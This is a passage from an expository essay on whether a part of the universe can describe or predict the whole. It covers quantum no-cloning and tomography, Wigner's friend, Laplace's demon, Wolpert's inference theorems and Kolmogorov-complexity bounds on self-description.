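A receiver might hope to get around this by copying the qubits first and measuring each copy differently. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, showed in 1982 that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof uses only the fact that quantum theory is linear, which means that a process acts on a superposition by acting on each of its terms. Suppose a machine copies both 0 and 1 correctly onto a blank qubit $|b\rangle$:

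$$|0\rangle|b\rangle \to |0\rangle|0\rangle, \qquad |1\rangle|b\rangle \to |1\rangle|1\rangle$$

By linearity, its effect on an equal superposition of 0 and 1 is

$$\frac{|0\rangle + |1\rangle}{\sqrt{2}}\,|b\rangle \;\to\; \frac{|0\rangle|0\rangle + |1\rangle|1\rangle}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Two genuine copies would instead be in the state

$$\frac{|0\rangle + |1\rangle}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{|0\rangle + |1\rangle}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{|0\rangle|0\rangle + |0\rangle|1\rangle + |1\rangle|0\rangle + |1\rangle|1\rangle}{2}$$

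The machine's two qubits always give the same result when measured, while two true copies would give different results half the time. The machine has produced an *entangled* pair, in which neither qubit has a definite state of its own.

This *no-cloning theorem* also rules out reading an unknown state exactly from a single copy, because anyone who could do that could use the description to prepare more copies. In *Is the Quantum State (an) Observable?*, Busch collects general proofs that nobody can determine the state of an individual system, and complains that physicists keep proposing new ways to do it because the proofs have gone largely unnoticed.

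When two switches copied the settings of two others, the part ended up with a correct description of the whole row. A quantum part can do the same only if the rest is known in advance to be in one of a set of perfectly distinguishable states, such as $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$. It can swap an unknown state into its own qubits, but the rest then loses that state. The theorem does not restrict copying a known state, so a part that somehow began with the correct description could prepare the state repeatedly.

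### What many copies reveal

If a source produces the same unknown state again and again, an observer can measure different things on different copies and work out the state from the statistics. Physicists call this *tomography*. Its cost depends on the dimension $d$, the number of amplitudes, which is $2^n$ for $n$ qubits. Two groups of researchers established in 2016 that an observer who wants every predicted probability to be right to within $\epsilon$ needs a number of copies of order

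$$\frac{d^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

even with the best possible measurements. For ten qubits and an error of 0.1, that is about 100 million copies, apart from a constant factor. For 300 qubits it is about $4 \times 10^{182}$. Knowing in advance that the state has no randomness mixed in reduces $d^2$ to $d$, but 300 qubits would still require about $10^{92}$ copies.

Nobody could learn the universe's wave function by tomography, because there is only one universe, and the source, the copies and the observer would all have to be inside it. Experimenters avoid this problem by studying small systems that they can prepare repeatedly. A demon that already knew the universe's wave function would not need tomography.

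An observer who only wants to answer particular questions about a state needs far fewer copies. In 2018, Scott Aaronson introduced *shadow tomography*, the task of estimating the probability of "yes" for each of $M$ given yes-or-no measurements without working out the state. He showed that the number of copies need only grow as a power of $\log M$ and in proportion to the number of qubits, rather than exponentially with the number of qubits. However, his method has to measure many copies jointly and may need an enormous amount of computation.

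In 2020 Hsin-Yuan Huang, Richard Kueng and John Preskill published a more practical method, *classical shadows*. In one version, the observer measures every qubit of each copy along one of three axes, $x$, $y$ or $z$, chosen at random, stores the choices and results, and can decide later what to ask about the state. To find out whether qubits 5 and 80 tend to agree along the $z$ axis, the observer uses the copies on which both were measured along $z$, about one in nine. The observer can use the same records to make this comparison for any other pair of qubits and any other pair of axes.

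With 300 qubits there are 44,850 pairs and nine combinations of axes for each pair, which gives 403,650 correlations. About 34,000 copies are enough to estimate all of them to within 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 99 per cent confidence. The records take up about 3.3 megabytes. The observer still does not know the state and cannot answer some questions about it. Only one copy in $3^k$ helps to estimate a correlation among $k$ qubits, so a correlation among all 300 is no easier to estimate than before. The method is useful because people usually ask about only a few qubits at a time.

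### Albert's automaton

All these limits apply to an observer outside the system it measures. In 1983 the philosopher David Albert argued that an observer that measures itself can do better in one respect. His example is an automaton, a machine that measures things and records the results, and he treated it as a quantum system like any other. In a simple version, the automaton has two memory registers, A and B:

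1. A qubit starts in an equal superposition of 0 and 1.
2. The automaton reads the qubit and records the result in register A. By linearity, the qubit and the register end up in the entangled state $|\Phi\rangle = (|0\rangle|0\rangle + |1\rangle|1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, where the second entry of each term is the content of register A.
3. The automaton tests whether the qubit and register A are jointly in the state $|\Phi\rangle$. They are, so the answer is certain to be yes and the test leaves the state unchanged. The automaton records "yes" in register B.
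4. Register A now correctly predicts what anyone who read the qubit would find, and register B correctly predicts the answer anyone who tested for $|\Phi\rangle$ would get.

No outside observer could make both predictions. To predict the reading of the qubit, an outsider needs a record that matches it, and making that record destroys the state $|\Phi\rangle$. The test for $|\Phi\rangle$ would then succeed only half the time. The automaton can't share its advantage either, because telling anyone the content of register A would also destroy the state. It can make both predictions because register A is part of the system being tested.

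Monton (1998), in *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement*, accepts that an observer could predict and measure both quantities, but denies that it could know both values at the same time. The objection is serious because the state after step 2 contains both results with equal weight. If the measurement had collapsed the superposition to a single result, step 3 would fail, because the test would give "yes" only half the time. If every result occurs, as in the many-worlds interpretation, each version of the automaton has a record that is correct only for that version.

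A third possibility is that register A has one definite content even though there is no collapse. The test might then change that content, for example from 0 to 1, with the qubit changing to match, and the automaton would have no way to notice. Standard quantum theory gives no probability for this. The prediction in register A would still be accurate, but the automaton could not trust it as a memory of what it first saw. Albert's argument therefore shows that the automaton has an unusual ability to predict, but whether this amounts to knowledge depends on what happens in a measurement.

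Yurov goes much further in *The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata*. He argues that Albert's automaton can in a sense "understand" both a formal system and a true statement that the system cannot prove, which is what Kurt Gödel's theorem requires of a mind that goes beyond the system. The argument depends on representing the proofs and the unprovable statement as two quantities that nobody can measure together. Yurov gives little reason to think that the proofs and the statement behave this way, and he admits that the argument is far from a rigorous proof.

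Albert's result is compatible with Breuer's *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (1996), which holds that an apparatus cannot determine whether it and the system it observes are jointly in a superposition, or whether one result has occurred and is merely unknown. Step 3 does test for this kind of superposition, but the test covers the qubit and register A and leaves out register B, where its own result goes. To test a system that includes register B, the automaton would need a register C, and so on. Each self-measurement leaves out the register that records it, as Breuer's theorem on self-measurement would also lead one to expect.

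### Wigner's friend and the state of her own laboratory

In a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner, the automaton is a person. Wigner's friend reads a qubit in a sealed laboratory, while Wigner, outside, describes the qubit and her memory by the entangled state $|\Phi\rangle$. He expects a test for that state to give "yes" every time. The friend, following standard practice, updates the qubit's state to match her result, and she then expects "yes" only half the time.

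Baumann and Brukner (2019), in *Wigner's friend as a rational agent*, describe how she could find out which prediction is right. She writes her prediction on paper and passes it out of the laboratory. The prediction is one half whichever result she saw, so it reveals nothing about the result and leaves the superposition intact. Wigner then performs the test and writes down the answer. The test doesn't change the state, so they can repeat this many times before opening the laboratory and comparing their lists. If quantum theory holds for the whole laboratory, her list gives a probability of one half and his contains only "yes". With a system that has 1,000 equally likely results instead of two, she would expect "yes" once in 1,000 tests, and Wigner would still get "yes" every time. She does not have to trust Wigner, because a machine she programmed beforehand could perform the test.

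Baumann and Brukner conclude that Wigner's friend should use two states: one for the qubit alone, based on what she saw, and $|\Phi\rangle$ for the whole laboratory. Wigner can tell her $|\Phi\rangle$ without disturbing anything, since it does not depend on her result. She then has an exact quantum description of a system that includes her own record. In Calude and colleagues' terms, this is a passive self-description, meaning that an outsider supplies it. The description is short because the state is simple. It leaves out the memory in which she keeps it, although another line could describe that memory too.

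The experiment requires near-perfect isolation. If any trace of her result escapes, such as an entry in a notebook that Wigner does not control, her prediction of one half is correct. No one could isolate a human being this well. In theories that modify quantum mechanics so that large objects cannot be in superpositions, the experiment is impossible even in principle.

Two papers treat the friend's prediction about Wigner's test differently. *Agreement and Compatibility in Wigner's Friend Paradox* (2026) presents the friend as assigning a probability of one half to its success, in apparent contradiction with Wigner. *Non-Absoluteness, Tracking, and Intersubjectivity in Perspectival Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) holds that she can put herself in Wigner's place and predict that the test will always succeed. On its account, her result is a fact only relative to her, so even after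 seeing 0, she should give only even odds that Wigner would find 0 if he asked her. The paper treats the answer she would hear Wigner report as a separate matter.

Reasoning from other people's records is also risky in these experiments. In the Frauchiger–Renner paradox of 2018, which combines two such laboratories, agents who all follow quantum theory reach contradictory conclusions. Aaronson, in *It’s hard to think when someone Hadamards your brain*, traces the paradox to an older one by Lucien Hardy. Alice and Bob each have one qubit of a pair in the state

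$$\frac{|00\rangle + |01\rangle + |10\rangle}{\sqrt{3}}$$

and each tests whether their qubit is in the state $|+\rangle$ or $|-\rangle$, which are $(|0\rangle + |1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(|0\rangle - |1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$. If Alice gets $-$, then Bob's qubit would be certain to read 1. If Bob gets $-$, then Alice's would be certain to read 1. Both get $-$ in one case out of twelve, yet the state contains no term $|11\rangle$, so the qubits can never both read 1.

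The contradiction disappears because each certainty is about a reading that nobody carried out. It returns in a more troubling form if the qubits are the memories of two observers, as in Aaronson's version, because "would read 1" then sounds like "saw 1". If someone else is about to test an observer's memory in this way, that observer cannot safely combine its own records with conclusions about other observers' records.

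### Whether the quantum state is something to encode

If the quantum state is a physical fact, as it is in the many-worlds interpretation, then a full description of the universe has to include all the state's amplitudes. Many physicists and philosophers instead take the state to represent what somebody knows or expects. Brukner, in *On the quantum measurement problem*, assumes that it represents a real or hypothetical observer's knowledge, relative to the experiments the observer can perform. On such views, as *A review and analysis of six extended Wigner's friend arguments* (2023) explains, Wigner and his friend assign different states because they know different things, though there is only one reality. The universe then has no single quantum state that a part of it could fail to store.

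QBism treats quantum probabilities as an agent's personal degrees of belief. According to *Respecting One's Fellow* (2020), the state Wigner assigns to his friend does not describe any of her properties, and an agent can apply quantum theory to any part of the world outside itself, including other agents. Taken strictly, the restriction to things outside the agent would stop the friend from assigning a state to a laboratory that includes her, although Baumann and Brukner list QBism among the interpretations that let her do so. If the states an agent assigns never include the agent, the regress of self-description does not start.

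An agent of this kind still knows things about itself. *What Kind of Relationality does Quantum Mechanics Exhibit?* (2025) considers the idea that Alice learns her own condition by interacting with another system and inferring her state relative to it. She would then need another interaction to learn the result of that one, and so on forever. The paper concludes that an observer has no quantum state relative to herself but can know her own present condition directly. The counting argument still applies to that knowledge, because results and records are facts even if quantum states are not. Under these interpretations, the part therefore doesn't need to encode amplitudes, but it still has too few states to record everything else.

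Other physicists think the quantum state represents incomplete knowledge of some deeper state. Svozil notes that a minority still hopes for a more complete theory than the present statistical one. In 2007, Robert Spekkens published a toy model that showed how much of quantum theory such a view could explain. The simplest system in his model has four possible states, numbered 1 to 4, so specifying its state takes 2 bits. Under the model's *knowledge-balance principle*, an observer who knows as much as possible has as many bits about the actual state as she lacks. She can therefore know at most 1 bit, for example that the state is either 1 or 2. There are six such pairs, and they behave much like six standard states of a qubit.

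Measurements in the model satisfy the principle because they disturb the system. Suppose an observer knows that the state is 1 or 2 and then measures whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. If the result is {1, 3}, she can infer that the state was 1 before the measurement. But the measurement has shuffled the state at random within that pair, so it is now equally likely to be 1 or 3, and she again knows only one of the two bits needed to specify the state.

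Cloning is impossible in the model too. The pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} share one state, so their overlap is one half. Two copies of each would have an overlap of one quarter, but the model's reversible operations only rearrange states, which cannot change an overlap. The model also has something like entanglement. Describing two systems takes 4 bits, of which an observer can know 2, and those 2 bits can specify that the systems are in the same state. She then knows as much about the pair as anyone can, but nothing about either system alone.

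In a world of $N$ such systems, a full description takes $2N$ bits, and no observer could know more than $N$ of them, even one outside that world with unlimited memory. Spekkens postulates this restriction rather than deriving it from the observer's size. An observer inside the world would also be limited by the counting argument, which allows a small part to hold far less than half of the full description.

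The toy model does not reproduce all of quantum theory. For example, it cannot produce the correlations by which entangled particles violate Bell's inequalities. A 2012 theorem by Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph also counts against extending it. They assumed that systems prepared independently have independent underlying states, and proved that no underlying state is then compatible with two different quantum states that are each as complete as quantum theory allows. In Spekkens's model, underlying state 1 is compatible with both {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and the proof that cloning is impossible depends on that overlap. Explaining the limits on measurement in his way therefore requires rejecting the assumption of independence.

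## Whether a perfect predictor must stand outside the world

If Laplace's demon is inside the universe, it needs data about the complete present state, storage for those data, enough speed to finish calculating before the event, and a prediction that does not change the predicted event. We can see which of these needs concern capacity by imagining that the demon has unlimited storage and asking which problems remain.

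### Data that arrive too late

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, argues that no part of the world can obtain the data needed for perfect prediction. In Newtonian physics, a list of past events, however long, doesn't settle what happens next unless it is complete, because something missing from the list could still interfere. Adding more events to the list can never show that it is complete.

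In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so to predict exactly what will happen where it is in an hour's time, the demon needs the present state of everything within one light-hour, but nothing beyond it. Light from the edge of that region takes an hour to arrive, so the demon would receive the last of the data at the same moment as the event, however much storage it had.

This argument depends on the shape of the universe. If space closed on itself and were small enough for light to have crossed all of it, the light reaching the demon could have carried information about every place at some earlier time. Ismael also makes a stronger claim, that distant events of this kind are not yet fixed and that the total state is "information from the future". One can doubt this, because relativity rules out only an absolute date for distant events, so they could still have a definite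 character. The demon lacks data about these events whether or not they are fixed.

### What it means to track a system

Storage is the only requirement that the demon clearly fails to meet for lack of capacity. In *Emergence, causation and storytelling*, Blundell (2016) argues that the demon would run out of storage long before it tried to describe the whole universe. He considers a system of $10^{23}$ particles, about the number of molecules in 3 grams of water. Physicists who study such systems often need numbers like $10^{23}!$, the number of ways to order $10^{23}$ things. This number is larger than $10^{10^{24}}$ and vastly exceeds the number of particles in the observable universe. Blundell concludes that the entire universe lacks the resources for a demon that could analyse "even a relatively limited macroscopic physical system".

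Whether that follows depends on what it means to track a system. Blundell describes tracking as matching the value of each physical variable to a stored number. By that definition, each classical particle needs six numbers, three for its position and three for its velocity. At 64 bits per number, $10^{23}$ particles take about $4 \times 10^{25}$ bits, and Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could store 250,000 times as much. Even specifying one of the $10^{23}!$ possible arrangements takes only the base-2 logarithm of that number, about $7.5 \times 10^{24}$ bits. For classical particles, the universe would run out of storage only if the demon needed separate storage for every possible arrangement, for example to give each its own probability. An arbitrary quantum state of so many particles would also need far too much storage.

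Blundell himself counts only the bits needed to record one state when he discusses the game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change according to a fixed rule. A grid of $10^{12}$ by $10^{12}$ cells has $10^{24}$ cells, so one configuration takes $10^{24}$ bits. He notes that this exceeds the storage of all the computers on Earth, but it is far less than the universe could hold. His estimate therefore does not rule out a classical demon that records 3 grams of water one state at a time, although predicting those states would soon require many more digits because of chaos.

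### Outrunning the world

A prediction is useless if it takes longer than waiting for the event, as Vastola (2020) points out in *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?* A demon that simulates the whole world step by step from inside it has only part of the world's energy to compute with. The limit on operations per second is proportional to energy, regardless of memory, so a demon with a thousandth of the world's energy can perform at most a thousandth of the operations that the world could in the same time. If the world worked at its limit and the demon had to reproduce every operation, simulating one second of the world's history would take the demon at least 1,000 seconds. It would also have to simulate itself running the simulation.

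But the demon may not have to reproduce every operation. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead with a fairly short calculation that doesn't follow every atom in the Moon. The demon's lack of speed is an obstacle only where no such shortcut exists.

In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* (2000), Wolpert proved that no one can build a computer guaranteed to process information correctly faster than the universe does. The result also applies to an infinitely fast computer, and even to one whose input already contains the correct answer, so it cannot be due to a lack of speed.

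### Wolpert's question to the demon

The difficulty is that the computer's answer is itself a fact about the universe. *Physical limits of inference* extends the result from computers to a wider class of devices, and Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a simpler version. Let $U$ be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws allow. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on $U$. The setup function $X(u)$ gives the device's configuration in history $u$, including the question it is considering, and the conclusion function $Y(u)$ gives its answer, yes or no. If $\Gamma(u)$ is the quantity in question, the device *infers* $\Gamma$ if, for every possible value $\gamma$, there is a setup $x$ such that

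$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; \big[\,Y(u) = \text{yes} \iff \Gamma(u) = \gamma\,\big] \quad \text{for all } u \in U$$

The definition covers observation, memory and control as well as prediction. It is also very lenient. Wolpert's smallest example has only three histories, shown here with the weather in place of his abstract quantity:

| History | Setup | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | clear |
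| b | 2 | no | clear |
| c | 1 | no | cloudy |

With setup 1, the device correctly answers "Will it be clear?" in both histories where that setup occurs. Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where the device correctly answers "no" to "Will it be cloudy?" The device therefore infers the sky, even though it could not have given any other answer with setup 2.

Wolpert's *first demon theorem* is that for every device there is some quantity it fails to infer, even by this standard. To prove it, he takes the device's own answer as the quantity and asks whether that answer will be "no". Answering "yes" is wrong, and so is answering "no". He also puts the question to Laplace himself, in a form that seems to be only about the outside world:

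1. Take all the histories in which Laplace is thinking "yes" at 11 o'clock.
2. Work out the states that the universe will be in at noon in those histories. Assume that the laws are deterministic in both directions, so that no other history leads to any of these states.
3. At 10 o'clock, ask Laplace, "Will the universe be in some other state at noon?"

If Laplace is thinking "yes" at 11, he predicts that the universe will be outside the listed states at noon, but it will be in one of them. If he is thinking "no", he predicts that it will be in one of them, but it will be outside. He is wrong in both cases. A team of demons with an overseer would do no better, because the whole team counts as one device.

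The *second demon theorem* shows that two devices cannot both infer each other's answers if people can set them up independently. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and ask Alice whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". Their answers match if Bob is right and differ if Alice is right, so they cannot both be right. In any group of such devices, therefore, at most one can infer all the others.

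Neither theorem depends on how much a device can store. When a lever joined all the switches, the part held a complete description of the whole. Yet if the part's switch also displays its answer, the part still cannot correctly answer whether that answer will be "no". The theorems also don't support the capacity argument, because a device that fails on a question about its own answer could still have room for a full description of the world, including that answer.

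The first theorem also guarantees only a narrow failure. If we ask the device whether its answer will be "yes", it is right whatever it answers. An observer elsewhere may also be able to predict the device's answer easily. Aaronson told Scientific American that this kind of limit had always seemed "pretty obvious" to him, and that he doubted Laplace would have disagreed. Wolpert agrees that the proofs are almost trivial, but thinks they are interesting for what they imply about knowledge.

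### Predictions that defeat themselves

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reaches a similar limit by letting a prediction affect the event it predicts. Its predictor has unlimited storage, perfect data and all the computing power it needs. It must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper to predict which number a machine will choose. The machine then reads the slip and chooses the other number. The prediction $P$ is correct only if it equals the machine's action $A$, but the machine ensures that $A = \text{not-}P$. If the predictor writes 0 whenever it finds no solution, anyone can work out that the machine will choose 1. The predictor can work this out too, but writing 1 would make the machine choose 0.

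To explain why an outside observer does not have this problem, Rummens and Cuypers write $U_0$ for the initial state of a deterministic universe. The laws then fix both the prediction and the action:

$$P = g(U_0), \qquad A = h(U_0)$$

An external predictor makes a prediction $P^*$ that is not an event in this universe. Requiring that prediction to be correct, $P^* = A$, adds one equation and one unknown, so there is always a solution. An embedded predictor's prediction $P$ is already one of the unknowns, so requiring $P = A$ adds only an equation. The result is three equations in two unknowns, which may have no solution. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism guarantees predictability only for a predictor outside the universe.

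This does not show that embedded prediction usually fails. $P = A$ is the condition for a successful prediction, and people build predictors to meet it. As Rummens and Cuypers acknowledge, we can predict Jupiter's orbit because our calculations have almost no effect on it. When a prediction does affect the event, so that $A = f(P)$, success requires $P = f(P)$. They expect such equations to have no solution in general. That is true of a machine that reverses a yes-or-no prediction, but many quantities vary continuously. Suppose that forecasters publish a candidate's expected share of the vote, $p$, and that publication changes the actual share to $0.6 - 0.2p$. A forecast of 50 per cent is then exactly right. More generally, if $f$ is continuous and maps every share between 0 and 1 to a share in the same range, at least one forecast is right.

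*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the paradox has any implication for the predictability of deterministic systems. This is correct for prediction from outside the world, where Rummens and Cuypers see no difficulty either, and for many predictors inside it. As Ismael notes, a machine that reads a slip and does the opposite is easy to predict if someone other than the predictor writes the slip. A predictor inside the world can therefore predict this machine, provided it stays out of the chain of causes that leads to the machine's choice.

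A predictor of everything would have to stay out of all such chains. Rummens and Cuypers borrow Popper's image of a "one-way membrane", which would let information in to the predictor but no influence out. They hold that no such membrane can physically exist, though the case of Jupiter shows that an approximation is sometimes good enough.

### Right about everything except itself

If the membrane were almost perfect, and the predictor had complete data, enough speed and more storage than everything else combined, none of the arguments about disturbance would rule out correct predictions of the rest of the world. Wolpert's second theorem also allows one device that can infer the answers of all the others. An embedded predictor might therefore seem able to be right about everything except itself.

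In practice the exceptions would spread. Suppose there are two lamps, one on a timer and one that an engineer has wired to light up only when the predictor's answer is "no". The predictor can always be right about the first lamp, but it is always wrong when asked whether the second will light up, even though that lamp is not part of it. The exceptions therefore have to include anything that depends on its answers like this. The effects of an answer can travel at up to the speed of light, so after a year the exceptions could be anywhere within a light-year. Keeping the answers secret would help only if the predictor also never acted on them, because people could notice what it did.

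A predictor can easily get some facts about itself right. In one of Ismael's examples, somebody asks an aspiring oracle what answer it is about to display, and whatever it displays is true. Ismael compares this to making a decision. A person deciding whether to raise her hand doesn't have to work out from the state of her brain what she will decide, because she makes either answer true by choosing it. For the same reason, she can't use the facts to pick an answer, so she needs some other basis, such as what she wants.

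### A demon outside the world

If no embedded predictor can be right about everything, we might put the demon outside the world. Rummens and Cuypers do not say whether their external observer is abstract, spiritual or material. If it is abstract, external predictability adds little to determinism, which already means that the present state and the laws imply the future.

If a demon outside our world is made of matter, it must be part of another world. A person running Conway's Game of Life on a computer is in a similar position relative to the grid. She can see every cell without changing it, and she can run a copy of the grid ahead of the original. She can do this because the grid is small compared with the world that contains her and her computer.

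A demon outside our universe could be large enough to store a description of it. But the demon and our universe would then be parts of a larger whole, and the demon could not describe or predict all of that whole, just as a demon inside our universe could not describe or predict all of ours. Standing outside can help only with a limited world, because nothing is outside everything that exists.

Even to predict only our universe, a demon outside it would need a way to learn its state. Someone running Conway's Game of Life can inspect the grid freely because its cells are ordinary computer memory, but quantum theory does not allow anyone to read an unknown state this way.

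### A demon that knows the wave function

*Quasi-determinism of weak measurement statistics* (2010) describes quantum theory as keeping the determinism of classical physics while ruling out complete knowledge. Suppose we avoid the problem of measurement by giving the demon the universe's wave function. Vastola explains that the equation governing the wave function is linear, so a small error in it doesn't grow. The demon would not need extra digits to make up for chaos, but it could not store an arbitrary wave function, which would have far too many amplitudes.

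The demon might not need to store data about the present state. Chen (2022), in *Strong Determinism*, calls a theory strongly deterministic if its laws allow only one possible history. His example is the Everettian Wentaculus, a version of the many-worlds interpretation with an added simple law that specifies a unique initial state. Anyone who knew these laws could in principle deduce the history of every branch, with no observations beyond those needed to confirm the laws. The demon would still need time and working memory for the calculation.

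The demon would still not know everything it wanted to know. Chen accepts that uncertainty about one's own location can remain in such a theory. If the demon is about to read a qubit in an equal superposition, it can deduce that one of its successors will see 0 and another will see 1. After the reading, but before looking at the record, each successor knows that both results occurred but not which one is in its own branch. The demon also could not be sure that the theory was true, because, as Chen allows, the theory may make the same observable predictions as theories that are not strongly deterministic. It could not correctly answer Wolpert's question either, since any successor that answered would give a false answer in its own branch.

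## Whether a regular world can be compressed into one of its parts

Chen's strongly deterministic laws are short, yet the whole history of a universe follows from them. If our world is like that, a small part of it could store the laws and the beginning as a short program that generates everything else. This is the strongest objection to the counting argument, which depends on the assumption that a full description takes as much storage as the thing described. In the MIRI essay, Demski and Garrabrant concede that a small agent "might know the true physics and initial conditions".

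How far such a world can be compressed depends on its Kolmogorov complexity. For a string of digits $x$ and a fixed universal computer $U$, this is

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits and $U(p)$ is what it prints before it stops.

A billion zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. The results of a billion coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a billion bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself. A string can look irregular and still have a short program, as the first billion digits of π do.

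The choice of computer makes only a limited difference to the world's complexity. Calude and colleagues cite a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's that a universal computer can imitate any other if each program is lengthened by a fixed amount, which doesn't depend on what the program prints. That amount can be large. On a computer with a built-in command "print our world", our world would have a complexity of a few bits, but only because the designer had put the description into the machine. A part of the world that holds a description must therefore also hold whatever it needs to interpret the description, or rely on something in the rest of the world to interpret it.

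### How large the part has to be

Let $R$ be the state of the rest at one moment, written as a string with a marked gap where the part's $n$ bits belong. Let $q$ be a shortest program for $R$, so that its length is $K(R)$. The part stores $q$ together with a fixed routine that does two things:

1. It runs $q$, which prints the state of the rest and leaves the gap empty.
2. It copies everything in the part's own storage, symbol by symbol, into the gap.

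The output is the state of the whole, including the part and the program in it. The routine uses $q$ twice, first as instructions and then as text to copy, as von Neumann's self-reproducing machine does with its blueprint. If the computer's language doesn't let a program read its own storage, a theorem of Stephen Kleene's provides the same effect at a fixed extra cost. With $c$ for the length of the routine, the description fits if

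$$K(R) + c \leq n$$

Any spare storage can hold other records, because the second step copies them too. The condition is also necessary, apart from the exact constant. Adding a short instruction to leave out the part turns any program for the whole into a program for the rest, so no program for the whole can be much shorter than $K(R)$.

Suppose the rest of the world has a trillion bits, but a million-bit program generates it, and the routine takes another 1,000 bits. A part with 1,001,000 bits of storage can then hold a full description of the whole.

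A tempting calculation gives a different answer. The part's file has some length $L$, and it has to describe both the rest and itself. Compressing the file does not help, because a shortest program is already almost incompressible: a much shorter program that printed $q$ could also run it, and would then be a shorter program for $R$. Adding the two costs gives

$$L \geq K(R) + L$$

which is impossible unless the rest costs nothing to describe. This is the regress of maps within maps, expressed in bits. The mistake is to add the two costs as if the file and the rest were unrelated. The file already determines the rest, so describing both takes only a constant more than describing the rest.

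### How rare such worlds are

Most strings cannot be compressed much. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ bits, but only $2^{N-k} - 1$ programs shorter than $N - k$ bits, and each program prints at most one string. So less than a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the strings can be shortened by more than $k$ bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in $10^{30}$ by more than 100.

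If a part of the world has $n$ bits and the rest has $m$, compression must shorten the description of the rest by at least about $m - n$ bits for it to fit in the part. This is possible for at most a fraction of roughly $2^{n-m}$ of the states of the rest, the same limit as for copying the rest switch by switch. Compression is therefore still subject to the pigeonhole bound, and only changes which states the part can describe, so that they are the regular ones.

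This does not show that our world is irregular. Regularity would be improbable if a coin toss had set each bit of the world's state, but nobody has a reason to think that happened. Under the *Solomonoff prior*, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss, the coin tosses set the bits of a program instead, and the world is whatever the program prints. A world with a program of 1,000 bits then has a probability of at least $2^{-1000}$, even if its state has a trillion bits. If coin tosses set the state directly, a world with a trillion-bit state would have a probability of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. The Solomonoff prior therefore favours regular worlds, but neither way of assigning probabilities is an observation about our world.

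No one could prove that our world has no short program, either. Chaitin showed that for any consistent system of axioms there is a number $L$ such that the system cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity exceeds $L$. A failed search for a short program is only weak evidence that none exists, although finding one would show that the complexity is low.

### Whether our world is one of them

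The known laws of physics are short, so the main question is how much information the initial state contained. The early universe was almost uniform, with tiny differences in density from place to place. Cosmologists describe these differences statistically, by how strongly the densities at two points are correlated depending on how far apart they are. That description may be short, but it applies equally to countless patterns of density, and the galaxies around us grew from one of them. A full description of what we see seems to require specifying which pattern that was.

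Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, argues that it does not, provided the whole is the universal wave function. His argument runs as follows:

1. The wave function soon after the Big Bang had a simple form that takes few bits to specify.
2. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, it could not be perfectly uniform. It was a superposition of many slightly different distributions of matter.
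3. Gravity is chaotic and amplified these differences, so the present wave function is a superposition of very different arrangements of stars and planets.
4. Interaction with the surroundings keeps an observer in any one arrangement from perceiving the others. This process is called *decoherence*.
5. The present wave function follows from the initial one and the law, so its complexity is still low, although every observer inside it sees a complicated world.

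Tegmark illustrates this with a physicist named Angélica, who prepares $n$ silver atoms with their spins pointing up along one axis and measures them along another, where up and down are equally likely. If no collapse occurs, she ends up in a superposition of all $2^n$ possible records. A short program specifies this superposition, but each version of Angélica has a sheet of paper with an apparently random string of $n$ digits. If she had measured along the original axis, every version of her would have written "up" every time, with no apparent randomness to explain.

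Small errors in the wave function do not grow, so chaos does not make it hard to specify. Tegmark counts a program as a description of the wave function if it can compute the function's value at any point to any required accuracy. Such a program could fit in a part of the world too small to hold a list of amplitudes.

The first step is the least secure. Tegmark assumes that the initial state was simple, since it may have resembled the vacuum of some future theory of quantum gravity, but he offers no independent evidence. The argument also requires that the wavefunction never collapses. Tegmark accepts that if measurement does select one result at random, each of Angélica's measurements adds one bit to the complexity of the world.

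Ćirković (2001), in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, adds the condition that evaporating black holes do not destroy information. If they do, as Stephen Hawking once proposed, the present state no longer follows from the initial one. Ćirković also requires that the branches never influence each other, because correlations between them could hold a great deal of information. This second condition seems too strict. A simple deterministic law governing all the branches together would also fix the correlations, and Ćirković allows that even a nonlinear law might leave the total information almost unchanged if it is deterministic.

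He also objects that physics deals only with the information observers find in their own branch. He compares the wave function to Jorge Luis Borges's *Library of Babel*, which contains every possible book of 410 pages. One sentence can describe the whole library, but specifying a single book takes about 6.1 million bits, as many as writing the book out.

A description of everything gets longer in the same way whenever it has to single out one item. For example, an arbitrary whole number $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) discusses this example, which is Tegmark's, in criticizing his claim that a multiverse is simpler than one universe. Singling out one Planck time in the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang takes about 203 bits, and singling out one Planck-sized cell in the observable universe takes about 615, so a time and a place together take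 only a little more than 100 bytes.

Specifying a branch takes a lot of information. The entropy of a litre of air is about $8 \times 10^{23}$ bits. If quantum events have determined which of its possible states the air is in, specifying that state in our branch takes about that many bits, or the capacity of 800 billion hard disks from 2007. A part of the world could therefore store Tegmark's short program and still lack the capacity to record the state of the air in a bottle next to it.

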